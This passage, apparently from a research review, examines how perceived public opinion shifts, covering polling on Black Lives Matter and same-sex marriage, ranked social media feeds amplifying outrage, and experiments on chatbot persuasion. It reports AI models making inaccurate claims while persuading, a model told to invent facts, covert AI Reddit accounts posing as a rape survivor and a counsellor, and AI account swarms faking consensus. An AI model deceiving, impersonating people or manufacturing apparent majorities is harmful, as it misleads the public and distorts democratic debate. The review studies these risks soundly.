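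Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that the news made people more comfortable showing views they already held, which the researchers call xenophobic. An earlier experiment in the weeks around the 2016 election found that Trump's actual victory had a similar effect.

The news also affected how opponents judged these people. In another experiment, about 1,800 Democrats each divided $2 between themselves and someone who had made the donation. They gave more to people who had donated publicly in areas Trump had won than to those who had done so in areas Clinton had won. A public donor in a Trump area might only be trying to please the neighbours, so the donation is weaker evidence of his own views. As an opinion seems to become more common, people therefore become more willing to express it, and its opponents punish them less for doing so.

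The researchers varied both the news and the anonymity, so their experiment gives better evidence of concealed opposition than most historical cases can. But it concerns only one donation on one day. The researchers add that hearing an opinion more often might eventually change private attitudes too.

### Black Lives Matter after 2020

Support for the Black Lives Matter movement peaked during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd in May 2020. These are the Pew Research Center's figures for American adults:

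| Date | Support (%) | Strongly support (%) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 67 | 38 |
| September 2020 | 55 | 29 |
| September 2021 | 55 | – |
| March 2022 | 56 | 26 |
| April 2023 | 51 | – |
| 2025 | just over half | – |

The first two rows come from a summary by NCRC, an American coalition of community organisations, and the next two from Hurst's *U.S. teens are more likely than adults to support the Black Lives Matter movement*. The last two come from Axios' *Support for Black Lives Matter movement lowest in 3 years* (2023) and Black Enterprise's *Confidence In Black People's Relationship With Police Remains Unchanged Since 2020* (2025).

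Support for Black Lives Matter fell by 12 points between June and September 2020, and by only a few more in the next five years. Some people may have warmed to the movement in June without thinking much about it, then drifted back. But protests had intensified after the shooting of Jacob Blake in August, so attention had not simply faded. Some people may have turned against the protests, and others may have felt less pressure to claim support they never had.

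The later decline may have had other causes. Axios mentions conservative opposition and reports of infighting and financial mismanagement. In Pew Research Center's *Support for the Black Lives Matter Movement Has Dropped Considerably*, most Americans said the increased focus on race had not improved Black people's lives, so some supporters may have been disappointed. The decline was also in support for a movement, which people can lose faith in without changing their views on race or policing.

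### Which kind is the decline over same-sex marriage?

Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that 65% of Americans supported legal same-sex marriage in a May poll, down from 71% in 2022 and 2023. The share who considered gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable was 62%, down from 71% in 2022. Republicans' support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2021 and 2022 to 37%, while Democrats' support was 87%, the same as in 2022.

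Gallup interviewed 1,001 adults by telephone, with a margin of sampling error of plus or minus four percentage points, according to *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026). If the earlier polls had the same margin, the margin for a change between two polls is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The six-point fall in support for marriage only just exceeds that. The nine-point fall in moral acceptance is clearer. So is the 18-point fall among Republicans, since the margin for that change would be about ten points even if each poll included only 300 Republicans. Polling by the Public Religion Research Institute also found a decline in support, from 69% in 2022 to 65%.

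The decline is hard to explain as a reaction to the 2015 ruling, because support rose for seven years after it. Opponents have mobilised, but that alone would not change how people answer a poll. Lawmakers in at least 11 states recently introduced measures calling for a ban on same-sex marriage, though a similar number of states have had bills to protect it.

Some Republicans may have become more willing to tell an interviewer about opposition they had always felt, but polling suggests that there was little hidden opposition. Only 54% favoured same-sex marriage in an online YouGov poll in July 2026, but Christianity Daily's *Support for Same-Sex Marriage Falls to 54%* reports that another 13% were unsure. Among people who gave a view, support was 63%, compared with 67% in Gallup's poll. The list experiments of 2012 and 2013 also found no clear evidence of hidden opposition.

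Drift also fits poorly, because it should have affected Democrats too. The most likely explanation is that private attitudes turned against same-sex marriage, mostly among Republicans. Gallup links the timing to conservative leaders' campaign against diversity programmes. Tony Perkins, who heads the conservative Family Research Council, attributes the shift to factors including pride parades, commercial surrogacy and gender transition among minors. Republicans' acceptance of changing one's gender fell from 22% to 5% between 2021 and 2026. Opposition on that issue may have spread to same-sex marriage, but these polls can't show that it did.

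Support for same-sex marriage among Republicans could also have fallen because supporters left the party. For that alone to lower it from 55% to 37%, about 29 of every 100 Republicans would have had to leave, all of them supporters. That many departures in four years is unlikely, and people who change parties don't lower the national figure. A survey that had followed the same Republicans since 2021 would show how many changed their minds.

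The trend among independents is less clear. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux call their views largely stable, but independents' support was 76% in Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025) and 67% a year later. Chance could account for much of that drop, because each poll includes only a few hundred independents.

### What makes a change last

Same-sex marriage has remained legal throughout this decline. By 2025 there were more than 800,000 married same-sex couples in the United States, and their relatives, employers and tax offices were used to treating them as married. Reversing the norm would mean changing those habits, whereas people can stop supporting Black Lives Matter without changing any such habits.

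A law can protect a norm only while the law remains in force. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Court should also reconsider its ruling on same-sex marriage. The Court has since declined one request to do so.

If the law did change, private conviction would matter more. A father who supports same-sex marriage because his daughter is gay will probably keep supporting it whatever his neighbours think, but a man who came to support it because everyone else seemed to support it could change back if their views seemed to change. Polls usually count both as supporters, so a large majority may be less secure than it looks.

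Party loyalty can strengthen a norm among some people and weaken it among others. According to ABC News' *How US adults' views on same-sex marriage have changed* (2025), about seven in ten Americans opposed same-sex marriage in 1988, with similar shares in both parties. By 2026 the parties were 50 points apart. A Republican who supports same-sex marriage now disagrees with most of her party. Even in a laboratory game, partisan labels were enough to stop groups from tipping. Democrats have hardly reacted to the change among Republicans. This division makes a nationwide reversal less likely, but the law may depend on which party holds power.

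### Do faster changes reverse more often?

Support for Black Lives Matter fell much faster than support for same-sex marriage, which had taken decades to build. Among Republicans, support for same-sex marriage rose from about a third in 2015 to 55% in 2021, but most of that gain has since been lost. These examples suggest that quick gains are fragile, although footbinding disappeared from Tinghsien within a generation and did not return.

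Two American opinion series and one Chinese custom are very weak evidence for a general rule, especially since one case concerns a movement, another a law and the third a practice. Measuring from a peak also exaggerates reversals. An unusually high reading is often partly due to chance or a passing event, so the next one is likely to be lower even if nothing else has changed.

The models don't imply that speed itself makes a change fragile. An information cascade can form quickly and break easily because it rests on very little evidence. In Granovetter's model, however, a crowd that tips in a few rounds can stay tipped after the conditions that started the change are gone. To find out whether faster changes reverse more often, researchers would need to choose a set of norm changes before knowing how they ended, then compare fast and slow ones that had similar support from law, habit and political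 parties.

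## Algorithmic feeds and moral outrage

Like courts, broadcasts, campaigners and neighbours, social media software can change what people believe about one another's views, because it chooses whose posts they see. A *chronological feed* shows the latest posts from the accounts a person follows. A *ranked feed* starts with the posts the person seems most likely to react to, and may include some from accounts they don't follow. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) explain in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of reaction, including sharing a post, replying to it and lingering on it for two minutes.

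Ranked feeds are the nearest precedent for AI systems changing perceived norms. The software argues for nothing, but it affects which opinions look common.

### How ranking could distort a norm

Suppose a town is arguing about Sunday opening on an online forum with a ranked feed.

1. A few residents with strong views write most of the posts about it.
2. Their angry posts draw more replies and shares than mild ones do.
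3. The software therefore shows the angry posts to more people.
4. Authors notice which posts did well and write more like them.
5. Readers conclude that the town is angrier and more divided than it is. Some join in, while moderates keep quiet.

By the end, the perceived norm has changed, even if nobody has changed their mind about Sunday opening. The psychologist Claire Robertson and her colleagues compare social media to a funhouse mirror for this reason, and argue that it produces pluralistic ignorance.

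*Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies that support the first step. These studies found that a politically extreme minority writes most of the political posts people see. The other steps need more explanation.

### Which posts people share

*Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "hate", was associated with about 20% more retweets, while words that were moral but not emotional made little difference.

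In the study's tweets about same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer, although the study is often described as evidence that outrage spreads. Most of these tweets were approving, and many used the hashtag #lovewins. People seem to have shared moral emotion that matched the prevailing mood, which was angry about climate change and celebratory about same-sex marriage.

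Burton, Cruz and Hahn objected in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* that correlations and standard significance tests are poorly suited to such noisy data. Further tests still found the effect, but it was smaller. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* an effect of 15% per word in a large preregistered replication, and 12% when they pooled the available studies.

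The difference between 20% and 12% matters if sharing compounds. Suppose that 20 of the forum's 100 posts are angry, that each angry post contains three moral-emotional words, and that the next day's feed shows posts in proportion to how often people shared them. At 20% per word, an angry post gets 1.2³, or 1.73, times as many shares as a mild one, and after three such rounds angry posts make up 56% of the feed. At 12% per word, they make up 41%. (Real feeds don't compound this neatly, and a correlation with certain words doesn't prove that the words caused the sharing.)

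### What the software adds

People might see angry posts only because they follow angry accounts. To separate that from the effect of ranking, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that each person's ranked feed would have shown, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in a mixed order.

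The tweets in the ranked feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Participants also felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their opponents after reading the ranked tweets.

Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they valued the political ones less than those in the chronological feed. When the researchers reordered each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted to see, the selection became less angry, partly because it left out many tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side hardly fell.

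The audit is good evidence of what Twitter's software selected that month. It may understate the software's long-run effect, because the people who wrote the tweets in both feeds had already learned what the software promotes.

### Learning to sound angry

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested whether likes and shares teach people to express more outrage. They trained a program to recognise moral outrage and ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. When someone's outraged tweets received twice as many likes and shares as usual, that person expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. The effect is small, but it could add up over years of posting.

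The researchers also ran two experiments with 120 people each, who repeatedly chose which of two tweets to post on a simulated social network, trying to collect as many likes as possible. Some participants had first scrolled through a feed in which nine of the twelve tweets expressed outrage. On their first turn, before they had received any likes, they were about five times as likely to choose an outraged tweet as a neutral one. Participants who had seen only neutral tweets were more likely to start with a neutral one, but they gradually switched to outrage when it earned more likes.

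People therefore copied the norm they saw and also responded to rewards. But they were trying to earn likes with tweets that other people had written, so their choices reveal little about their own convictions. The analysis of real tweets measured the outrage people expressed, not what they felt. Some users may have exaggerated to please their followers, which would be a mild form of preference falsification.

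### Overestimating other people's anger

For a 2023 study, Brady and colleagues messaged people within 15 minutes of their tweeting about American politics and asked how outraged they had felt. Other people then read the tweets and guessed the authors' outrage. Across three rounds, readers overestimated it by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, but they did not overestimate happiness. Readers who used social media more to follow politics made larger errors. Readers may have misread the tweets, or authors may have written more angrily than they felt, and the study could not fully separate these explanations.

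The researchers next built two feeds from these tweets. The people who wrote the tweets in each feed had reported the same average outrage, but one feed used tweets whose outrage readers had greatly overestimated. People who saw that feed rated the network's collective outrage at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for the other feed. In a further experiment with 1,200 people, those who saw the overestimated feed also considered outraged tweets more appropriate to post in that network. They guessed that the network's members would rate their political opponents at 16 on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), while those who saw the other feed guessed 48.

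These differences are large partly because the researchers chose tweets that earlier readers had misjudged. The experiment shows that people infer a group's norms from a handful of posts, and it suggests that the angriest posts influence them most, since participants rated the group as angrier than the average of its tweets. But the participants were judging an unfamiliar network, and the study didn't test whether they would revise their beliefs about their own neighbours. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found duplicated observations in the first three studies, but the results held after correction.

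### Did feeds change attitudes?

During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. Those users saw a different mix of political posts and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

Two later experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or contempt for democratic rules, and the extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds or added more of them to others'. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and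 colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | From ranked to chronological | Up to three months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues, 2024 | 91% less exposure to hostile posts | One week | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a 100-degree scale |
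| Piccardi and colleagues, 2024 | 23% more exposure to hostile posts | One week | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues, 2023 | From chronological to ranked | Seven weeks | Views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues, 2023 | From ranked to chronological | Seven weeks | None detected |

Piccardi and colleagues note that a two-degree change equals about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. That comparison makes the effect sound more durable than anyone has shown. When they surveyed participants the day after the experiment ended, the changes in anger and sadness reported during scrolling were no longer detectable. The margins of error are also wide, and the one around the smaller estimate only just excludes zero.

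In the seven-week experiment on X, 25% of people who switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents. The ranked feed showed more posts by conservatives and political activists, and far fewer by news organisations. The experiment tested only X's software in 2023, and software that favoured other posts might have moved opinion differently.

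### Why the results differ

The short length of the trials does not fully explain why some found no effect, because the shortest trial found one and the longest did not. The type of change made to the feed matters more. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to make people dislike the other party, whereas switching a whole feed to chronological order changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out.

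Gauthier and colleagues suggest another reason why turning off the ranking may have no effect. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, and those accounts would still appear if they returned to a chronological feed. This resembles the hysteresis in Granovetter's crowd, although here each person's list of followed accounts preserves the change.

The same reasoning could explain the results from Facebook and Instagram, whose users had spent years with ranked feeds. But only about 1,200 of the participants on X had started with the chronological feed. They had chosen it themselves and may have differed from other users in ways the researchers didn't measure.

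The two experiments on X also disagree about whether ranking affects hostility between parties. X's own ranking had no significant effect in either direction. Neither experiment reported what participants thought *most other people* believed, so the perceived norm could have changed without showing up in the results.

### Effects that need everyone to be exposed

All these trials changed the feeds of scattered individuals. Milli and colleagues point out that this design does not measure what happens when ranking changes what everyone posts.

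Suppose that the ranked feed directly raises a resident's public anger by 2 points on a 100-point scale. Suppose also that each resident becomes 0.8 points angrier for every point by which the town's average anger rises. If one person in a large town switches to the ranked feed, she becomes 2 points angrier and the average hardly moves. If everybody switches, the rise r must satisfy

r = 2 + 0.8r

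so r is 10 points.

A trial would still find only 2. If half the town switches, the average rises by 5 points, which adds 4 points to everyone's anger. The half with the ranked feed rises by 6 and the other half by 4, so the difference between them is 2. The comparison group has been affected too, and subtracting its result removes the collective part of the effect. (If the 0.8 were above 1, each rise would produce a larger one, as at the tipping point in Granovetter's model.)

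Nobody has measured this multiplier for moral outrage. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.8, the full effect would be 2.2 points, and the individual trial would be nearly right. The multiplier could even be negative if people who are tired of anger respond to it by posting calmly. A null result in an individual trial is compatible with a large collective effect but is not evidence of one. To measure the collective effect, researchers would have to change the feeds of whole communities and compare them with others, as Paluck did with radio in Rwanda. That is harder on a platform whose users follow people all over the world.

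### From selecting posts to writing them

The problem with individual trials also applies to AI systems that produce their own text. If a company gives a new chatbot to a random sample of users and finds no change in their moral views, it has not tested what happens when everyone they know uses it too. The results from X also suggest that withdrawing a system may not undo its influence.

Other findings about feeds transfer less well to chatbots. A ranking algorithm can promote only what somebody has posted, and most posts about same-sex marriage were approving, whereas a chatbot can argue for a position that almost nobody holds. Posts in a feed are also direct, if biased, evidence of a norm, because they are other people's public expression and usually show how many people approved. A chatbot's answer is not direct evidence of a norm, and each user receives it alone, like the CDs in Quialana.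 Evidence that feeds distort perceived norms is therefore more relevant to AI-run accounts that pass for people than to private conversations with a chatbot.

Language models can also rank posts. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, a model scored political posts while people waited about three seconds for their feeds to load. With different instructions, it could have pushed down posts for or against euthanasia. Across all the groups, 74% of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the reordering did not measurably change how much time they spent on it.

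## Private persuasion by chatbots and whether it becomes public

A chatbot, unlike ranking software, can write an argument for a particular reader and answer her objections. Researchers have measured how much these conversations change people's opinions, but they know much less about whether other people learn of the change.

### How far one conversation moves a political opinion

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after chatting, for nine minutes on average, with a model instructed to persuade them. In the average condition, their agreement moved 9.4 points further than that of people who had no such conversation.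 A conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

Tailoring arguments to each listener with personal information, a common worry about AI, added less than half a point to the persuasive effect. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably of equal size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after that initial stage. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Telling them to frame the argument in terms of the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling them to be persuasive.

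Some of what made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the later version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate. But the false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it became less accurate without becoming more persuasive.

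People's views of presidential candidates are harder to move. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an election. In the United States, the chatbot shifted candidate ratings by a couple of points on a 100-point scale. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. In Canada and Poland, the average shift was about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. Americans may have had firmer views of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris than Canadians and Poles had of their candidates.

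*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, compared AI models with 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters chose the policy issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for cash prizes. The AI models still moved listeners 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. When listeners could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser.

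The models' main advantage was speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and listeners mostly couldn't tell them apart.

### Moral judgements

These experiments mostly concerned policies and candidates. People can change their minds about a tax without feeling that they used to be bad people, but that may be harder with abortion. A few smaller experiments have tested moral judgements directly.

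In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one chatbot that argued from fixed moral rules and another that argued from overall well-being. They asked 124 people to judge 20 moral dilemmas alone, then to discuss each with one of the chatbots a week later and judge it again. People moved towards the principles of the chatbot they had talked to. Afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.9 to 1.0 standard deviations in how much weight they gave to rules and to consequences. Two weeks later, they still differed by 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations.

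The researchers interpret this persistence as a sign that participants had internalised the arguments. But the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so some people may have remembered their earlier answers. In a second experiment, 274 Americans also rated 11 proposed policies, on subjects including abortion, euthanasia and compulsory vaccination, which the chatbots were not trying to promote or oppose. The rule-based chatbot seemed to make people less willing to vote for each of the 11, while the other had no consistent effect. This estimate is indirect, based on how the chatbot changed people's answers to the dilemmas and how those answers related to their policy views, so it is weaker evidence than a plain difference in support between the groups would be.

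Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot then argued for greater leniency if the rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for greater strictness if it was below. Ratings of the acts it defended fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts it condemned rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, though those figures come from only 26 people. Views on punishment did not change consistently.

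The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues report checks for this drift, but their comparison scenarios started near the middle on average, so they were not a good test of it.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that the chatbot's advice on a moral dilemma affected people's judgements even when it gave no reasons. This matters for whether such influence counts as persuasion or manipulation.

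All three papers used invented cases that participants may never have considered. None had a chatbot argue with people about a moral commitment they had held for years, and effects on such commitments would probably be smaller.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

AI can also influence people while helping them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant changed both the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

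*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers one possible explanation. It found that people who write with an opinionated assistant shift from searching their memory for ideas to evaluating and elaborating on the assistant's. Some of these writers may come to believe what they have written, as with Kuran's citizens, who had to give reasons for positions they did not hold.

A writing assistant can change what people say publicly before it changes what they privately think, or without changing what they think. Readers will usually take a post written with its help for the writer's own opinion, even if she doesn't hold it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies this effect on readers. If thousands of people accept similar suggestions, their posts will look like thousands of independent judgements.

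### Three ways a private conversion could go

A conversation with a chatbot changes at most one mind and informs nobody else. Suppose that several people in the village with the Sunday rule ask a chatbot about it and decide that the shops should open. Three outcomes are possible:

- The change stays hidden. They would vote differently in a secret ballot, but they go on supporting the rule in public because their neighbours still seem to.
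- The change lowers their thresholds. They say nothing yet, but each would now join a smaller group of open opponents, so the next public event will have a larger effect.
- The chatbot also tells them what other people think. Their perceived norm changes along with their private attitude, and some of them speak out because they expect company.

To find out how often private changes become public, researchers would need to follow people after the chatbot conversation and record what they say to others.

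### What people say to others afterwards

One study came close to testing whether private persuasion becomes public by asking people to write mock social media posts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had nearly 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. In the first experiment, the model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Arguing against the theory also had a large effect on the mock posts, but arguing for it had little.

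So private changes of similar size may differ greatly in how visible they are to others. Participants may have been embarrassed to endorse a conspiracy theory in front of other people. If the same holds for moral views, people whom a chatbot persuades of an approved view will say so more readily than those it persuades of a disreputable one. Private persuasion would then tend to reinforce the existing public norm.

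In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 participants discussed a social issue with a chatbot and then by text with another person. Those whose chatbot had consistently opposed them were more likely to change their opinion during the second discussion. Those whose chatbot had always agreed with them used more agreeable language with the other person. The chatbot's influence therefore carried over into conversation with someone else, but the study was small and the researchers had arranged the discussion. It examined opinions, communication and impressions of the other person, not beliefs about what most people think.

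*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, asked participants whether friends and family shared their belief, but only before they talked to the AI. Asking again afterwards would have shown whether the conversation also changed the perceived norm.

### The same nudge in two societies

A petition is a better test of willingness to act than an opinion rating. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signers had to give their name and email address to the organisation behind the petition. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

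The approaches that changed attitudes most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who already did. A chatbot might therefore lower people's thresholds for acting without changing what they think. But contradicting one's neighbours is much harder than signing an online petition, so a chatbot's effect on that kind of action could be far smaller.

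Granovetter's model shows why even a small change in thresholds could matter. Suppose that two large societies both have normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 25, but the standard deviation is 12 in one and 8 in the other. In the first, 4% of people act, since Φ((4 − 25)/12) = Φ(−1.75), or about 4%. Now suppose that chatbots lower everyone's threshold slightly:

| Mean threshold | Standard deviation 12: share acting | Standard deviation 12: tipping point | Standard deviation 8: share acting | Standard deviation 8: tipping point |
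|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.0% | 8.6% | 0.1% | 17.5% |
| 24.7 | 5.3% | 6.9% | 0.1% | 17.1% |
| 24.6 | Nearly 100% | None | 0.1% | 17.0% |

When the mean falls to 24.7, the more varied society looks almost the same as before, but it is easier to tip. At the old thresholds, a protest that brought in another 2% of the population would have died out, because it would have raised participation to only 6%, below the tipping point of 8.6%. The same protest now raises participation to 7.3%, past the new tipping point, and nearly everyone follows. At 24.6, the low resting point disappears, so participation rises without a protest, slowly for dozens of rounds and then quickly.

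In the less varied society, the same nudges have no visible effect because hardly anyone is willing to act first. Its mean threshold would have to fall to about 18 before the change started by itself, a drop about twenty times as large.

This calculation is not a forecast, because nobody has measured the thresholds for a public moral norm in either kind of society, and nobody knows how much a conversation with a chatbot changes a person's threshold. A chatbot that lowered the thresholds of one person in five by two points would lower the mean by 0.4, which is enough to tip one society but far too little to tip the other. The outcome depends mostly on how thresholds were distributed before anyone used a chatbot, but also on whose thresholds fall. If the chatbot affected only people with thresholds of 60 or more, the change would be no more likely to start.

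### When the chatbot describes public opinion

Someone who asks a chatbot about assisted dying may also want to know what most people think of it. An accurate answer could correct pluralistic ignorance, as the survey figures did for the husbands in Riyadh, but a wrong or outdated answer could create it.

People may also respond to another listener's agreement during the conversation. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) added a second AI agent to a persuasive dialogue as a fellow listener. Participants changed their attitudes more when this agent accepted the argument than when it did not, and their own acceptance rose noticeably when the agent gave in. An AI listener was therefore enough to produce some conformity.

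Like someone who listened to the CDs in Quialana, a person who hears about public opinion from a chatbot doesn't know whether others have heard the same thing. A very popular chatbot might work more like the poll in the colour game, because Marta could guess that her colleagues had asked the same question and got the same answer. But she couldn't check without bringing it up at work.

### Paid volunteers and rival chatbots

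There are good reasons to doubt that these experiments describe what chatbots do in everyday life. The participants were volunteers, and Hackenburg's teams paid them. In the contest with debaters, a typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes, a long time for people to discuss policy with a chatbot they could close. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election study knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Science Media Centre Spain adds that the researchers did not measure how anyone voted.

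The effects also fade. In the 2025 study of 707 issues, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In a follow-up that was not preregistered, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their 2026 attitude experiments again, typically ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A person who talked to a chatbot once would retain little of the change by the time of a public event a year later.

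Repeated conversations could offset some of this loss. If each conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of any change survives each month, a single conversation would leave a change of 4 points after a month. With a conversation every month, the change remaining just before each new one would eventually level off at about 6.7 points. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, which these experiments did not test.

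Competition between chatbots might also limit the effect. In the study of conspiracy theories, a second AI conversation lowered belief by 19.2 points after the first had raised it, leaving people more sceptical than at the start. A rival chatbot might lower belief by less, because in this second conversation the AI also told participants that they had been misled in the first.

Rival chatbots may make a society less stable even if their effects cancel out on average. Suppose that in the more varied society, one chatbot lowers half the population's thresholds by 2.5 points and a rival raises the other half's by the same amount. The mean stays at 25, but the thresholds spread out enough that the low resting point disappears and nearly everyone ends up acting. If each person used both chatbots instead, the effects could cancel within each person, leaving thresholds unchanged.

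These doubts have to be weighed against the number of people a few models reach. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. By comparison, the fundraising firm that supplied the canvassers for the Save the Children experiment had raised money for the charity from 22,583 donors in seven years. Most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with moral controversies, but even a very small share of 1.2 billion users is a lot of people. When a developer changes how its model answers a moral question, the change can affect all those people at about the same time and in the same direction. Hackenburg and colleagues note that developers could influence public debate simply by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

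Researchers could begin to test whether this influence becomes public by adding two questions to experiments like these. After the conversation, they could ask participants what share of their neighbours agree with them. A week later, they could ask whether participants had told anyone they had changed their minds.

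## AI accounts that simulate public agreement

Software can run social media accounts under invented names, and its posts look like those of real people. If a thousand such accounts praise the same view, a reader may conclude that the view is common. *Synthetic consensus* is the appearance of wide agreement that coordinated artificial accounts create. A chatbot that persuades people one at a time doesn't create this appearance, because it tells them nothing about one another.

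In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Science, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and 20 colleagues warn of "swarms" of AI-run accounts that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal in different voices, adjust to how people respond and need little human supervision. Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated a script, which made them easier to detect.

### From fake accounts to a changed norm

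The argument needs four premises:

1. AI accounts can pass for people.
2. Readers infer from these accounts what most people think.
3. That inference changes what the readers say in public.
4. What they say then influences other readers in the same way.

Schroeder and colleagues cite research in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones. An account is harder to fake than a single text, because it needs a plausible history and may have to answer questions.

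Researchers at the University of Zurich covertly ran AI accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum, for months before the experiment became public in April 2025. The accounts sometimes posed as people such as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. In an unpublished draft, the researchers claimed that the AI comments were several times as persuasive as human ones and that no user had suggested AI was writing them. These results carry little weight. The analysis never went through peer review because the team dropped its plans to publish after an outcry over the lack of consent. Members of the forum also go there to have their views challenged, which makes them unusually easy to persuade. And the experiment measured the persuasiveness of single comments, so it provides little evidence about the effects of apparent majorities.

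There is better evidence that people infer norms from posts. In experiments by Brady and colleagues, participants judged an unfamiliar network's norms from a handful of tweets. Perceived norms can also change what people say and do publicly. News of Trump's local victory made people in Pittsburgh more willing to support an anti-immigration group openly. The closest evidence for feedback between readers is Salganik and Watts's experiment with a reversed song ranking, in which false popularity partly became real.

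None of these three experiments used AI accounts or followed the whole sequence. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms they describe as "conditional claims", which depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts. Their preprint, *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025), more boldly suggested that swarms might create an illusion of majority agreement "within days".

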